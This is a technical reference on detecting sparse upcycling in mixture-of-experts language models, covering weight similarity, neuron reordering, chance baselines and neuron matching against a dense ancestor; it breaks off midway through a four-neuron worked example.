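# Detecting sparse upcycling and expert reordering in mixture-of-experts weights

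## How a dense model is turned into a mixture of experts

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that uses only a small fraction of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, on each piece of input. Developers can train one from random starting values, or they can take a trained "dense" model, which uses all its weights on every input, make many copies of one part of it, and continue training. The second method is called sparse upcycling, and the original model is called the dense ancestor.

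The copies start out identical and diverge only during training, so the finished weights may still show where they came from. An outsider can therefore look for upcycling in a published model even if its developer hasn't said how training began. The result is evidence about the model's origin and about how much computation went into it, since the total for an upcycled model includes the computation used to train the original dense model.

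### The feed-forward layer and its neurons

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. Upcycling makes several copies of the feed-forward layer.

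In current models this layer consists of three weight matrices: gate, up and down. Lo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*, write its output for a token vector x as

FFN(x) = W_down (W_up x ⊙ Act(W_gate x))

Here Act is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each entry of a vector, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The up and gate matrices each turn x into a longer vector. The layer applies Act to the gate matrix's output and multiplies the result entry by entry with the up matrix's output. The down matrix then brings the product back to the original length of x.

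The same computation can be split into neurons. Neuron i consists of row i of the gate matrix, row i of the up matrix and column i of the down matrix. The two rows produce a single number for the token, and the neuron contributes its column multiplied by that number. The layer's output is the sum of these contributions. The order of the terms does not affect the sum, so two layers with the same neurons in different orders compute exactly the same function.

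### Experts and the router

A mixture-of-experts layer has several feed-forward layers in parallel, called experts, where a dense model has one. A small layer called the router scores the experts for each token and picks the few that will process it.

*Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes Mixtral 8x7B, a model from the French company Mistral AI. The model has 32 layers with 8 experts in each, and every token uses 2 experts per layer. The token vector has 4096 entries (the hidden size), and each expert has 14,336 neurons. The router in each layer is a 4096 by 8 matrix of weights, and multiplying the token vector by it gives eight scores. The model keeps the two highest scores and applies the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that add up to one. If the two highest scores are 2 and 1, the weights are about 0.73 and 0.27, and the layer's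 output is 0.73 times the first expert's output plus 0.27 times the second's.

With these dimensions, most of the model's weights are in its experts. One 4096 by 14,336 matrix has about 58.7 million weights, so an expert with three such matrices has about 176 million. Eight experts in each of 32 layers account for 45.1 billion of the model's 47 billion weights. Each token uses only about 13 billion weights.

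Training usually includes a loss term that keeps the router from sending most tokens to a few experts. The common form, given in *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), multiplies each expert's share of the tokens by its average router probability, adds up the products and multiplies the sum by the number of experts. With eight experts, the result is 1 when the load is even and 8 when one expert gets everything, and training pushes it down. The term matters for upcycling because an expert that receives no tokens would stay close to the layer it was copied from.

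### The upcycling recipe

*Sparse Upcycling* (Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2022) set out the recipe that later work treats as standard. It converts trained versions of T5, a language model, and the Vision Transformer, an image model. The new model has the same number of blocks as the old one, with the same shapes. Embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors), attention, normalization and the output layer carry over unchanged. In each block chosen for conversion, every expert starts as a complete copy of that block's feed-forward layer. The router has no counterpart in the dense model, so it starts from random values, which in the language models came from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02. Training then continues with the old batch size and weight decay, and the learning-rate schedule resumes where it stopped.

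Applied to a dense ancestor of the right shape, the recipe would yield a model of Mixtral's dimensions as follows. (Mixtral's actual training method is undisclosed, as Lo and colleagues point out.)

| Part | What the developer does | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, attention, normalization, output layer | Copies each once, unchanged | Under 2 billion weights |
| Feed-forward layer | Copies it 8 times in every block | 5.6 billion weights become 45.1 billion |
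| Router | Creates it from random values | 32,768 weights per block, about 1 million in all |

In the original experiments, Komatsuzaki and colleagues converted only every other block of the language models, beginning with the second, but gave each converted block 32 experts. The smallest T5 model grew from 248 million weights to 2 billion, and the largest from 2.85 billion to 26.26 billion. Half of the dense model's feed-forward layers are therefore copied only once into the new model, as the attention weights are.

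The new model's quality just after copying depends on how it weights its experts. In a layer like Mixtral's, the two chosen experts are identical at that point and their weights add up to one, so the weighted sum equals the old feed-forward output exactly. Many routers instead apply softmax to all the scores and then keep the top two without rescaling. If eight experts have nearly equal scores, each weight is about one eighth, and the layer's output shrinks to about a quarter of its former size. Komatsuzaki and colleagues also used expert choice, in which each expert takes the tokens that score highest for it, and some tokens reach no expert. Their upcycled models therefore started below the dense model's quality, and the gap grew with the number of experts. Rescaling the weights to add up to one helped the image models but slightly hurt the language models, whose average on the SuperGLUE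 language tests was 78.8% with rescaling and 79.3% without. Continued training recovered the lost quality in either case.

### Why the copies diverge

Identical networks that receive identical training stay identical. The router breaks the tie, because it sends different tokens to different experts.

The copied experts become different through their gradients, the quantities from which training computes each change to the weights. An expert's gradient is a sum over the tokens that reached it, with each token's correction multiplied by the expert's router weight for that token. Just after copying, all the experts are the same function, so a given token produces the same correction whichever expert handles it. The first updates can therefore differ only because the experts receive different tokens or have different router weights. After that, the experts are no longer the same function, so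 their corrections differ too.

Training starts slowly with identical experts. While they remain identical, the output of a Mixtral-style layer does not depend on which two the router selects, so only the balancing term trains the router, not the prediction error. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) go further in *Marco-MoE*, arguing that identical copies provide "no initial gradient variance between experts". Taken literally, that is too strong, because a random router already divides the tokens unevenly and tends to send similar token vectors to the same expert. But they are right that plain copies have little to specialize on at first, so they give part of each expert new random values.

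A simpler remedy is to add a little random noise to each copy. Komatsuzaki and colleagues tried this and found that small amounts had little or no effect, while large amounts made the model worse. Models whose experts started from entirely random values caught up only after a large amount of training. A developer who wants the full benefit of the ancestor therefore has reason to keep the copies close to it at the start, which helps anyone who later looks for traces of it.

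The router varies more from one project to the next. In *Router Upcycling*, Ran, Zhao and colleagues (2025) copied the feed-forward layers of a Qwen model with half a billion weights eight times and used two experts per token, but built the routers from the dense model's attention weights. In their tests, average accuracy was 45.83 with these routers and 43.78 with random ones. *MoEMB* (2026) describes tests of three ways to initialize the router in an image-and-text model: random values, the same row for every expert, and zeros with a positive bias. The router is therefore poor evidence of ancestry, since it inherits nothing from the dense model in the standard recipe, and the form of any inheritance in other recipes depends on the method.

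### Why developers upcycle

Upcycling is attractive because it reuses the training already done on the dense model. Komatsuzaki and colleagues name two situations in which it makes sense. In the first, a developer has a trained model and only a modest budget for improving it. In the second, a developer planning a large model is unsure whether a dense design or a mixture of experts will work better, and can train the dense one first and convert it once it stops improving. With 46% to 55% extra training, their upcycled T5 models beat the dense originals by 1.5 to 2 points on SuperGLUE.

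The head start from upcycling disappears with enough further training. In the Allen Institute for AI's earlier OLMoE study, a model trained from scratch caught up with the upcycled one after about 500 billion tokens. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* that the institute trains its own mixture-of-experts models from scratch because they plan to use far more tokens than that. They still consider upcycling attractive when a suitable dense model exists and the further training is short.

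Other developers were still upcycling in 2026. Alibaba's Marco-MoE models, with 8 and 17.3 billion weights, were both made from the dense model Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has 0.6 billion, and trained on about 5 trillion more tokens. *Mamoda2.5* (2026) describes an image and video model that started from the dense model Wan2.2 5B because training from scratch is "prohibitively expensive". NVIDIA's Megatron Core, a widely used training library, has the conversion built in, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). In *Reversible Foundations*, Shravan (2026), who grew a model with about 120 billion weights from a dense one with 1.78 billion, calls upcycling "a standard production move". Many of these recent projects cut the feed-forward layer into slices or copy only some of its neurons, which makes upcycling harder to detect than in the plain recipe.

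### Measuring likeness

Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how alike two sets of weights are. To compute it for two lists of numbers, one multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of both lists. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the lists (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2), the products add up to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 and each list has length 3, so the similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89. Doubling every number in one list doesn't change the similarity, because it depends only on direction. Similarity ranges from 1 for lists with the same direction to −1 for lists with opposite directions, and the lists (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, −2) have a similarity of 0.

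To compare two weight matrices, one lists the entries of each, about 58.7 million numbers for one matrix of a Mixtral expert, and computes the similarity of the two lists in the same way. Two experts copied from the same layer start with a similarity of 1. *Qwen3.5-2B-MoE-2x (sparse-upcycled, experimental)*, a hobbyist's model card, describes a model made by copying each feed-forward layer of a small Qwen model into two experts with a little added noise. After training, the two experts had an average similarity of 0.86. The model predicted text far worse than the original, so this figure illustrates the measure but does not indicate how fast experts drift apart in a successful run.

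### What an examiner can ask, and where to look

Someone who has a model's final weights but no record of its training can try to determine from the weights whether the model was upcycled and, if so, which dense model it was copied from and how much training followed the copying.

The recipe leaves evidence in three places. One is the embeddings, attention and normalization, which the developer copied once. An examiner can compare these directly with the same parts of a suspected ancestor, and a close match shows that one model descends from the other or that both have a common source. It does not show that the experts are copies, because a developer could keep the attention weights and start the experts from random values, as Komatsuzaki and colleagues did in one of their comparisons.

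An examiner can compare the experts with the ancestor's feed-forward layer in the same block. This parent similarity is the most specific evidence of upcycling, and it can identify one ancestor among several candidates if the examiner has the right model. Many dense models are public, but the ancestor may be a developer's internal model that the examiner can't obtain.

When no candidate source model is available, an examiner can still compare the model's experts with each other. High similarity between experts in the same layer suggests a shared starting point, but that starting point may not have been a dense model. Developers sometimes enlarge existing mixture-of-experts models partway through training, as Shravan describes, and duplicating an expert to do so would also leave similar experts.

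The amount of later training is the hardest of the three things to recover. An expert generally drifts further from its ancestor as training goes on, but the drift also depends on the learning rate, the data and the number of tokens the router sent to that expert. An examiner therefore can't convert a similarity of 0.6 into a token count without comparable runs of known length. The examiner also needs to have aligned matching neurons, because cosine similarity compares entries by position, and a copied layer with its neurons shuffled can appear unrelated to the original.

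## How alike copied experts should be, and what reordering can hide

Simple geometry predicts how an expert's similarity to its dense ancestor relates to its similarity to the other experts, and how similar unrelated weights are by chance. But a developer can rearrange a layer's weights without changing anything the model computes, so an examiner has to deal with that possibility first.

### Four changes that leave the output identical

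Renumbering the experts is the simplest change. Mixtral's router has 4096 weights for each expert, called that expert's router row. If a developer moves an expert to another position and moves its router row with it, every token still reaches the same experts with the same gating weights. The eight experts in each layer can be ordered in 8! = 40,320 ways.

The developer can reorder the neurons within an expert, as long as each neuron's gate row, up row and down column move together. A Mixtral expert has 14,336 neurons, so it has 14,336! possible orders, or about 10^53,000. The developer can choose the order separately for each of the model's 256 experts.

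Rescaling multiplies a single neuron's up row by a nonzero factor and divides its down column by the same factor, which leaves the neuron's contribution to the output unchanged. The factor can be negative because the two sign changes cancel. The gate row generally can't be rescaled this way because its output passes through the nonlinear function Act.

Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, takes neuron reordering and positive rescaling to be harmless in this sense and builds a measure of relatedness that ignores them. The measure uses only the weights of two models and gives a distance from 0 to about 1.57. Ritch proves that the distance is zero between models that differ only by these and certain other output-preserving changes. In tests on a Qwen3 and a Llama model, the measured distance between the altered and original models stayed below 0.000005. (The other changes include rotations of the hidden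 state, which affect every layer at once and matter mainly for tests of whole models.)

The fourth change affects only the router. It adds the same vector to every router row, which shifts all of a token's scores by the same amount. The two highest scores remain the two highest, and their weights stay the same because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. For example, scores of 5 and 4 give the weights 0.73 and 0.27, as do scores of 2 and 1. If the router instead applied a function such as a sigmoid to each score separately, the shift would change the weights.

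Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, prove that renumbering and this shift are the only general ways to change a softmax router without changing the layer's output when each token uses two or more experts. With one expert per token, a developer can also multiply the whole router by a positive number. Their proof covers experts with the simpler ReLU nonlinearity and requires the experts to be different functions, which freshly upcycled experts are not. For trained models, an examiner comparing two routers should first subtract each router's average row from all of its rows, as Tran and colleagues do, or a meaningless shift could hide a match.

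Ordinary training is unlikely to make any of these changes. Zhang and Goldstein (2026), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, explain why this holds for continuous changes such as rotations. If moving the weights in some direction does not affect the output, it does not affect the error either, so the gradient in that direction is zero. The argument is not exact for AdamW, the usual training algorithm, but they still detected ancestry in models trained with it on trillions of further tokens. Neuron order cannot change gradually in this way, and for two neurons to swap, each one's weights would have to become the other's. An upcycled neuron should therefore keep its position unless someone moves it. Zhang and Goldstein report that comparable rearrangements inside attention layers are extremely rare.

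### What each change does to the measured similarity

Renumbering the experts hides almost nothing. Suppose a layer has three experts, with similarities of 0.5 between experts 1 and 2, 0.3 between 1 and 3, and 0.2 between 2 and 3. If the developer swaps experts 1 and 3, the 0.5 and the 0.2 trade places in the similarity table, but the average and the largest value stay the same. When comparing two Mixtral-sized models, there are 40,320 possible ways to pair their experts in each layer, but only 64 similarities to compute, and the largest of these usually make the right pairing obvious.

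Shuffling neurons distorts a comparison of whole matrices far more. If a matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), swapping them gives a matrix whose cosine similarity with the original is 0, although it contains the same rows. The cosine of two whole matrices is an average of the cosines between rows at the same position, with longer rows counting for more. A random shuffle leaves only one neuron in its place on average, however many neurons there are. A Mixtral expert has 14,336 neurons, so in a shuffled copy that one neuron contributes only about 0.00007 to the similarity. The other positions hold unrelated neurons whose cosines nearly cancel. The measured similarity therefore falls from 1 to almost 0, even though every neuron still has an exact copy in the other matrix.

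A developer could also shuffle the dense model's neurons once before copying them into all eight experts. This would leave sibling similarity unchanged but eliminate parent similarity. High sibling similarity with no parent similarity could therefore mean that the examiner has the wrong ancestor, or that the ancestor is right but its neurons were shuffled before copying.

Rescaling moderately lowers the measured similarity. If all up rows have the same length and the developer multiplies half of them by 10, the cosine between the whole matrix and the original is 0.77. Reversing the signs of half the rows instead gives a cosine of 0. An examiner can undo both effects by comparing neurons individually, ignoring their lengths and allowing for a sign change shared by the up row and down column.

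### The product rule for siblings

Once the neurons are in matching order, parent similarity predicts sibling similarity. Scale the ancestor's weights and each expert's weights to length 1, and write them as p and e_i. If expert i has parent similarity c_i, its weights split into a part along p and a part at right angles to it:

e_i = c_i p + √(1 − c_i²) q_i

Here q_i is a vector of length 1 at right angles to p. Multiplying out the expressions for two experts gives their sibling similarity:

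s_ij = c_i c_j + √(1 − c_i²) √(1 − c_j²) r_ij

The last factor, r_ij, is the similarity between q_i and q_j. This residual similarity measures what the two experts have in common beyond the ancestor. The equation is exact, whatever happened in training. If the experts drifted independently, r_ij is close to zero, because independent directions in a space of millions of dimensions are nearly at right angles. The sibling similarity is then approximately c_i times c_j. The algebra is the same as for partial correlation in statistics, but its application to experts is this reference's own.

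Two experts that each have a similarity of 0.6 to their parent should therefore have a similarity of 0.36 to each other. Lo and colleagues measured similarities of about 0.6 between Mixtral's experts and the dense model Mistral 7B, and mostly 0.2 to 0.4 between the experts, a range that includes the predicted 0.36.

The rule still holds if training shrinks the inherited weights, as long training appears to do. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compared three specialist models for mathematics and code with the general Qwen2.5 models they came from. For the two code models, the total change was about nine tenths as large as the original weights. A change of that size at right angles to the original weights would leave a cosine of about 0.74, but none of the three specialists had a cosine above 0.60. Part of the change must therefore have pointed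 back against the original weights. Weight decay, a standard setting that steadily shrinks weights during training, would have this effect. Shrinkage lowers c_i, but it doesn't make the q_i of different experts more alike.

Whether the drifts are independent depends largely on the data. Altaf trained copies of two small models on instructions, Wikipedia text and Python code, then compared the resulting changes in their weights. Changes from different kinds of data had cosines of 0.003 to 0.006, while changes from different samples of the same kind of data had cosines of 0.08 to 0.42. Overlap between the samples can't explain all of the higher similarity, since the two Wikipedia runs shared 1% of their training rows and still had cosines of 0.08 in one model and 0.33 in the other.

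Experts in the same layer fall between these cases. The router sends them different tokens, but from the same mixture of data, and they train inside the same network. With parent similarities of 0.6, a residual similarity of 0.1 would raise the sibling similarity from 0.36 to 0.42, and one of 0.4 would raise it to 0.62. The higher figure is probably too high for long training, because Altaf's runs used only about five million tokens each. Ritch compared two versions of Pythia-410M that began from the same random weights and trained on nearly identical text. Their distance was 0 at the start, 1.46 after 4,000 steps and 1.55 after 143,000, close to the 1.57 expected for unrelated models. Similar data evidently did little to keep their weights alike over a full training run.

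### Siblings that are too alike, or not alike enough

If the sibling similarity is well above the product, the experts share something the supposed ancestor lacks. Training may have moved all the experts in the same direction (shared drift), or the developer may have copied them from a later checkpoint (a saved stage of training) of the ancestor than the one the examiner has.

In the second case, let t be the similarity between the earlier checkpoint and the true source. If the experts drifted independently from the true source, their similarity to it is the square root of their sibling similarity, and their similarity to the earlier checkpoint is t times that square root. For example, if every expert has a similarity of 0.6 to the earlier checkpoint and the sibling similarity is 0.49, the experts' similarity to the true source is 0.7, and t is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86.

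A shared stage of training can make models' changes from their base look similar. *ACLArena* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on four kinds of tasks in sequence. The total changes from the base model looked similar after the later stages because each total included the earlier stages. The cosines between the changes added by individual stages were at most 0.004 in absolute value.

Shared drift can produce the same pattern without any later checkpoint. In *Model Stock*, Jang, Yun and Han (2024) fine-tuned the image-and-text model CLIP 50 times from the same starting weights, changing only the random seed. The finished models lay at nearly equal distances from a common center that was not the starting point, in directions at right angles to each other. No run reached that center, but judged from the finished models alone, it would look like the weights they had all branched from. An examiner can't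 use sibling similarities to distinguish such a center from a real checkpoint, and would need to find the later checkpoint and show that the parent similarity rises to the predicted value.

An examiner who has no candidate parent can average the experts and search for public models that resemble the result, provided that the experts' neurons are in matching order. In the CLIP experiment, the distance to the center fell from 13.1 for a single model to 9.2 for the average of two and 5.6 for the average of five, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models. By the same reasoning, averaging eight experts that have a similarity of 0.6 to the parent and 0.36 to each other gives weights with a similarity of 0.90 to the parent. If the experts' similarity to each other is 0.49, the average should reach only 0.81.

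Three sibling experts are also enough to estimate how similar each one is to their common parent. If the products of parent similarities are 0.42 for experts 1 and 2, 0.35 for 1 and 3, and 0.30 for 2 and 3, then expert 1's parent similarity is √(0.42 × 0.35 / 0.30) = 0.7, and those of experts 2 and 3 are 0.6 and 0.5. With more experts, different sets of three should give consistent estimates, and large disagreements would mean that some experts share drift or have a different origin.

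Sibling similarity can also fall below the product if training pushes experts to opposite sides of the ancestor. Eight vectors can't all point in opposite directions from one another, so the average residual similarity among eight experts can't be lower than −1/7. If all eight have a parent similarity of 0.6, their average sibling similarity is at least 0.27. A lower figure would indicate a measurement error, such as neurons out of order in some of the experts.

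### Chance levels for whole matrices

To judge whether a similarity is meaningful, an examiner needs to know how similar unrelated weights would be. The usual starting assumption is that unrelated weights point in random directions. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) shows that the cosine between two random vectors with p entries is approximately normal, with mean zero and a standard deviation of about 1/√p. For a Mixtral expert's gate matrix, which has 58.7 million entries, the standard deviation is 0.00013. By this standard, a similarity of 0.01 is 77 standard deviations from zero and is overwhelming evidence of a relationship.

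That figure applies only when the examiner compares the matrices without reordering their neurons. Searching for the best neuron order raises the similarity of unrelated matrices too. Zhang and Goldstein face the same problem when they search for reorderings of a model's hidden channels, so they multiply the probability of a chance match by the number of possible orders.

For two random matrices the size of those in a Mixtral expert, the probability of reaching a cosine of c in one fixed order is roughly exp(−58.7 million × c²/2). Their correction multiplies this probability by 14,336!, the number of possible orders, whose natural logarithm is about 122,900. A cosine therefore provides no evidence until it exceeds √(2 × 122,900 / 58.7 million), or about 0.065. A whole-matrix similarity of 0.05 is unremarkable after the best possible reordering, although it would be practically impossible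 by chance without the search. The evidence grows very quickly above the threshold, and at 0.1 the corrected probability is below 10 to the power −74,000.

### The point at which neuron matching fails

Comparing individual neurons gives nearly the same threshold. One neuron's gate row has 4096 entries, so its cosine with a random row typically has a size of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. The largest cosine among 14,336 random rows is much higher. A standard approximation for the largest of n random cosines, √(2 ln n / d), where d is the number of entries, gives 0.068, slightly above the expected value of about 0.062. Across all pairs of rows in two such matrices, the formula of Cai, Fan and Jiang for the largest cosine gives about 0.09.

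A neuron is easy to match when its cosine with its true partner is well above its highest cosine with any unrelated neuron. A true cosine of 0.6, or even 0.2, is high enough. As the true cosine approaches 0.07, some unrelated neuron will often have a higher one.

*Database Alignment with Gaussian Features* (Dai, Cullina and Kiyavash, 2019) makes this limit precise for two lists of random vectors, where each vector has a correlated partner at an unknown position in the other list. The result depends on the mutual information between partners, which measures how much one vector reveals about the other. For a cosine of ρ, it equals −(d/2) ln(1 − ρ²), or about dρ²/2 when ρ is small. Most pairs can be recovered once it exceeds ln n, and all of them once it exceeds 2 ln n. Setting dρ²/2 equal to ln n gives ρ = √(2 ln n / d), the same expression as for the best accidental match.

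Joining a neuron's gate row, up row and down column into one vector triples the number of entries and lowers the limit by a factor of √3. The examiner should first scale the three parts to equal length, so that any rescaling by the developer has no effect. The table applies these formulas to experts of two sizes. The smaller experts are from the DeepSeekMoE model, which has 1,408 neurons per expert and a hidden size of 2,048.

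| Expert size | What the examiner compares | Entries per neuron | Best accidental match, and limit for matching most neurons | Limit for matching all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | Gate, up or down alone | 4,096 | 0.068 | 0.096 |
| Mixtral | All three joined | 12,288 | 0.039 | 0.056 |
| DeepSeekMoE | Gate, up or down alone | 2,048 | 0.084 | 0.119 |
| DeepSeekMoE | All three joined | 6,144 | 0.049 | 0.069 |

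Siblings reach these limits much sooner than an expert and its ancestor do. Under the product rule, two siblings have a similarity of 0.068 when each has a similarity of 0.26 to the ancestor. If similarity to the ancestor falls below 0.26, an examiner using only gate rows could no longer match most neurons between two separately shuffled experts, but could still match each expert's neurons to the ancestor's until that similarity falls to 0.068. Finding the ancestor is therefore useful even when the examiner already suspects upcycling from the siblings.

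How similar the experts remain matters more than which matching method is used. *Gaussian Database Alignment and Gaussian Planted Matching* (2023) compares the best possible method with simpler versions that drop some of its constraints. Both need the same correlation to recover nearly all pairs, but the simpler versions need a stronger correlation to recover every pair. An examiner does not need every pair to establish a common origin.

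Another check needs no cosine threshold. Shuffling neurons moves the three parts of each neuron together, so matching by gate rows and matching by up rows should give the same pairs. If the two matchings were random and unrelated, they would agree on one neuron on average, and the probability of agreeing on ten or more would be about one in nine million. Agreement on a few hundred of 14,336 neurons would therefore be strong evidence of a common origin, even if most of the matches were wrong.

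### Detecting a common origin without matching

An examiner can sometimes tell that two layers are related even when they can no longer pair the layers' neurons. K and Nazer (2022), in *Detecting Correlated Gaussian Databases*, study a test that adds up the inner products of every vector in one list with every vector in the other. That total equals the inner product of the two lists' sums, so the order of the vectors doesn't affect it.

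For random vectors, their test works when ρ² is well above 1/d. With 4096 entries, this means a cosine well above 0.016, compared with the matching limit of 0.068. They also prove that no test can work far below ρ² = 1/(d√n), which is a cosine of about 0.0014 for a Mixtral expert. A single layer gives weak evidence near 0.016, but an examiner can combine the evidence from all 32 layers. Neuron matching does not benefit in the same way, because each layer can have its own shuffle.

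Another approach uses the Gram matrix, which is the transpose of a weight matrix multiplied by the matrix itself. For a Mixtral gate matrix, it is a 4096 by 4096 table showing how strongly each pair of input channels occurs together across the neurons. Reordering the neurons leaves it unchanged. Tran and colleagues use Gram matrices to pair up experts before aligning the neurons inside them.

Raw Gram matrices can be misleading if an examiner compares them by cosine. Even for random weights they have large positive entries on the diagonal, and two unrelated matrices of Mixtral's size would have Gram matrices with a cosine of n/(n + d), or 0.78. Ritch subtracts the average diagonal value before comparing, which removes this effect. For random weights whose true neuron pairs have a cosine of ρ, the corrected Gram matrices then have a cosine of about ρ². A parent similarity of 0.2 would give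 0.04, more than a hundred times the chance spread of 0.00035. (These two formulas are also this reference's own derivations.)

### Trained weights are not random

All of these thresholds are based on the assumption that unrelated weights point in random directions. This seems nearly true of whole matrices from separate models. Altaf found that two published checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, which users would expect to be successive stages of one model, had a cosine of 0.00 across all 112 matrices and did not share their initial random weights. Zhang and Goldstein trained four models with 291 million weights each, using two random seeds and two datasets. Models with different seeds showed no significant match in their embeddings, even when trained on the same data, but their attention weights developed some similar patterns.

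The assumption is weaker for averages and for experts within one model. Lo and colleagues averaged the gate rows of each expert in DeepSeekMoE, a model trained from scratch. The averages of different experts sometimes had similarities above 0.4, whereas random rows would give about 0.02. The experts' gate rows evidently share a mean, perhaps because all the experts process token vectors with a common component.

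This common mean can have a large effect on averages even when it is tiny. In a DeepSeekMoE expert, averaging 1,408 rows cancels most of what distinguishes them and leaves the shared part. A mean that accounts for only 0.05% of the rows' squared length would be enough to produce a similarity of 0.4 between the averages, but would add just 0.0005 to the whole-matrix similarity. The test of K and Nazer is therefore unsafe for gate rows in its simple form, because it compares the sums of these rows, and experts with no common origin would appear to have one. Subtracting the average row from each matrix prevents this false alarm but also removes everything the test measures. Gram matrices and neuron matching remain usable after the subtraction.

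Outlier channels, the positions in the token vector where weights are much larger than elsewhere, cause a different error. They leave the average cosine at zero but make large accidental values more common, because a few entries dominate the comparison. Suppose that 10 of the 4096 channels have weights ten times the usual size. The rows then behave as if they had only about 250 entries, and the highest accidental cosine among 14,336 neurons rises from 0.07 to nearly 0.3. This happens only if both layers have their outliers in the same channels. That is plausible for experts in one model, because they receive the same token vectors, but there is no reason to expect it in unrelated models.

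Altaf's measurements suggest that the effect is typically much milder than in this example. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the participation ratio, a measure of how many directions a matrix effectively uses, averaged 0.54 of its maximum, compared with 0.75 for random matrices of the same shapes. That reduction would raise accidental cosines by about 19%, and Mixtral's matching limit from 0.068 to 0.081. The effect may be larger than average for gate matrices, because a related measure that emphasizes the strongest direction was about one-seventh as large for them as for random matrices.

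A random baseline is therefore only a minimum standard, as Altaf also argues. The difference between the two unrelated OLMo checkpoints looked about as far from random noise as a fine-tuning update did. An examiner can get a more realistic baseline by matching an expert's neurons to feed-forward layers from other blocks of the suspected ancestor. Those layers take input from the same channels and may have similar means and outliers, but the plain recipe does not copy the expert from them. Nearby blocks make the best controls because means and outliers can change with depth.

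## Matching experts to a dense ancestor

To test whether a mixture-of-experts model came from a particular dense model, an examiner pairs each expert's neurons with the neurons of the dense model's feed-forward layer. A standard algorithm finds the pairing that makes the two layers most alike. The examiner then runs the same search on unrelated layers for comparison, because the search makes any two layers look somewhat alike. The basic test needs only the two models' weights.

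### The procedure

1. Check that the two models keep their hidden channels (the positions in the token vector) in the same order. Take the embeddings of the tokens that both vocabularies contain, put them in two matrices E and E′ with the tokens in the same order, and compute EᵀE′. This table has a row for each channel of one model and a column for each channel of the other. If the largest entry of nearly every row is on the diagonal, the order is the same. If the largest entries are elsewhere but still pair the channels one to one, reorder the ancestor's channels to match.
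2. Pair the layers. The plain recipe turns block 12 of the dense model into block 12 of the new one, so start with equal numbers. If the models have different depths, compare every layer of one with every layer of the other.
3. Take one expert and its partner layer, and scale every gate row, up row and down column to length 1. For expert neuron i and ancestor neuron j, compute the cosine g between the gate rows, u between the up rows and v between the down columns. The score is S_ij = (g + |u + v|)/3. The absolute value gives full credit to a neuron whose up row and down column have both changed sign.
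4. Find the one-to-one pairing of neurons with the highest total score.
5. Record the average score of the matched pairs (the parent similarity), the share of pairs that score above the level found in the controls, and the number of neurons whose partner has the same position in the other layer.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with the wrong layers of the suspected ancestor and with layers of the same shape from unrelated models.

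Every later cosine compares the weights channel by channel, so an examiner who skips the first step may miss a real copy. Zhang and Goldstein first replace the table EᵀE′ with the nearest orthogonal matrix, and they offer the row-by-row reading as a faster alternative to a full search.

The fourth step is a linear assignment problem, which means choosing one entry from each row and each column of a table to make their sum as large as possible. Repeatedly taking the highest remaining score does not always give the largest sum. For example, if the first row has scores of 0.50 and 0.45 and the second has 0.44 and 0.10, taking the 0.50 first leaves only 0.10 for the second row, for a total of 0.60, while the other pairing gives 0.89. The Hungarian and Jonker-Volgenant algorithms always find the largest sum, and Jonker-Volgenant is usually faster.

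Researchers who compress mixture-of-experts models already use this step to line up the neurons of two experts before combining them. *Merge, Then Compress* (2023) shows that this alignment clearly improves the merged model's performance. In *Shape Mutating Expert Compression*, Chakrabarti, Roy and colleagues (2026) join each neuron's gate, up and down weights into one vector and minimize the total squared distance between matched neurons. The sum of the squared lengths is the same for every pairing, so this is equivalent to maximizing the total inner product, and neurons with large weights count for more. That suits compression, whereas the procedure above scales the three parts first to guard against rescaling.

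*SLEM* (2026) applies a single pairing to all three matrices, as the procedure above does, while Lo and colleagues match each matrix separately. A single pairing uses more evidence per neuron, but an examiner still needs separate pairings to check whether they agree.

### A four-neuron example

In this example, each neuron is a vector of four numbers. Experts A and B began as copies of the ancestor. Their neurons have since changed a little, and someone has shuffled each expert's neurons into a different order.

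| Position | Ancestor | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 2, 1, 0) | (0, 1, −2, −2) | (2, −1, 0, 2) |
| 2 | (2, −2, 0, 1) | (2, 2, 0, 1) | (0, 2, −2, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 0, −2, −2) | (1, 0, −2, 2) | (2, 1, 2, 0) |
| 4 | (0, 1, −2, 2) | (2, −2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0, −2) |

Every vector has length 3, so the cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their entries, divided by 9. For A's first neuron and the ancestor's third, the products are 0, 0, 4 and 4, so the cosine is 8/9. The next table gives all the cosines in ninths.

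| Expert neuron | Ancestor 1 | Ancestor 2 | Ancestor 3 | Ancestor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | −4 | **8** | 1 |
| A2 | **8** | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| A3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | **8** |
| A4 | 1 | **8** | 0 | −4 |
| B1 | 2 | **8** | −2 | 3 |
| B2 | 2 | −3 | 2 | **8** |
| B3 | **8** | 2 | −2 | −3 |
| B4 | 6 | 0 | **6** | −3 |

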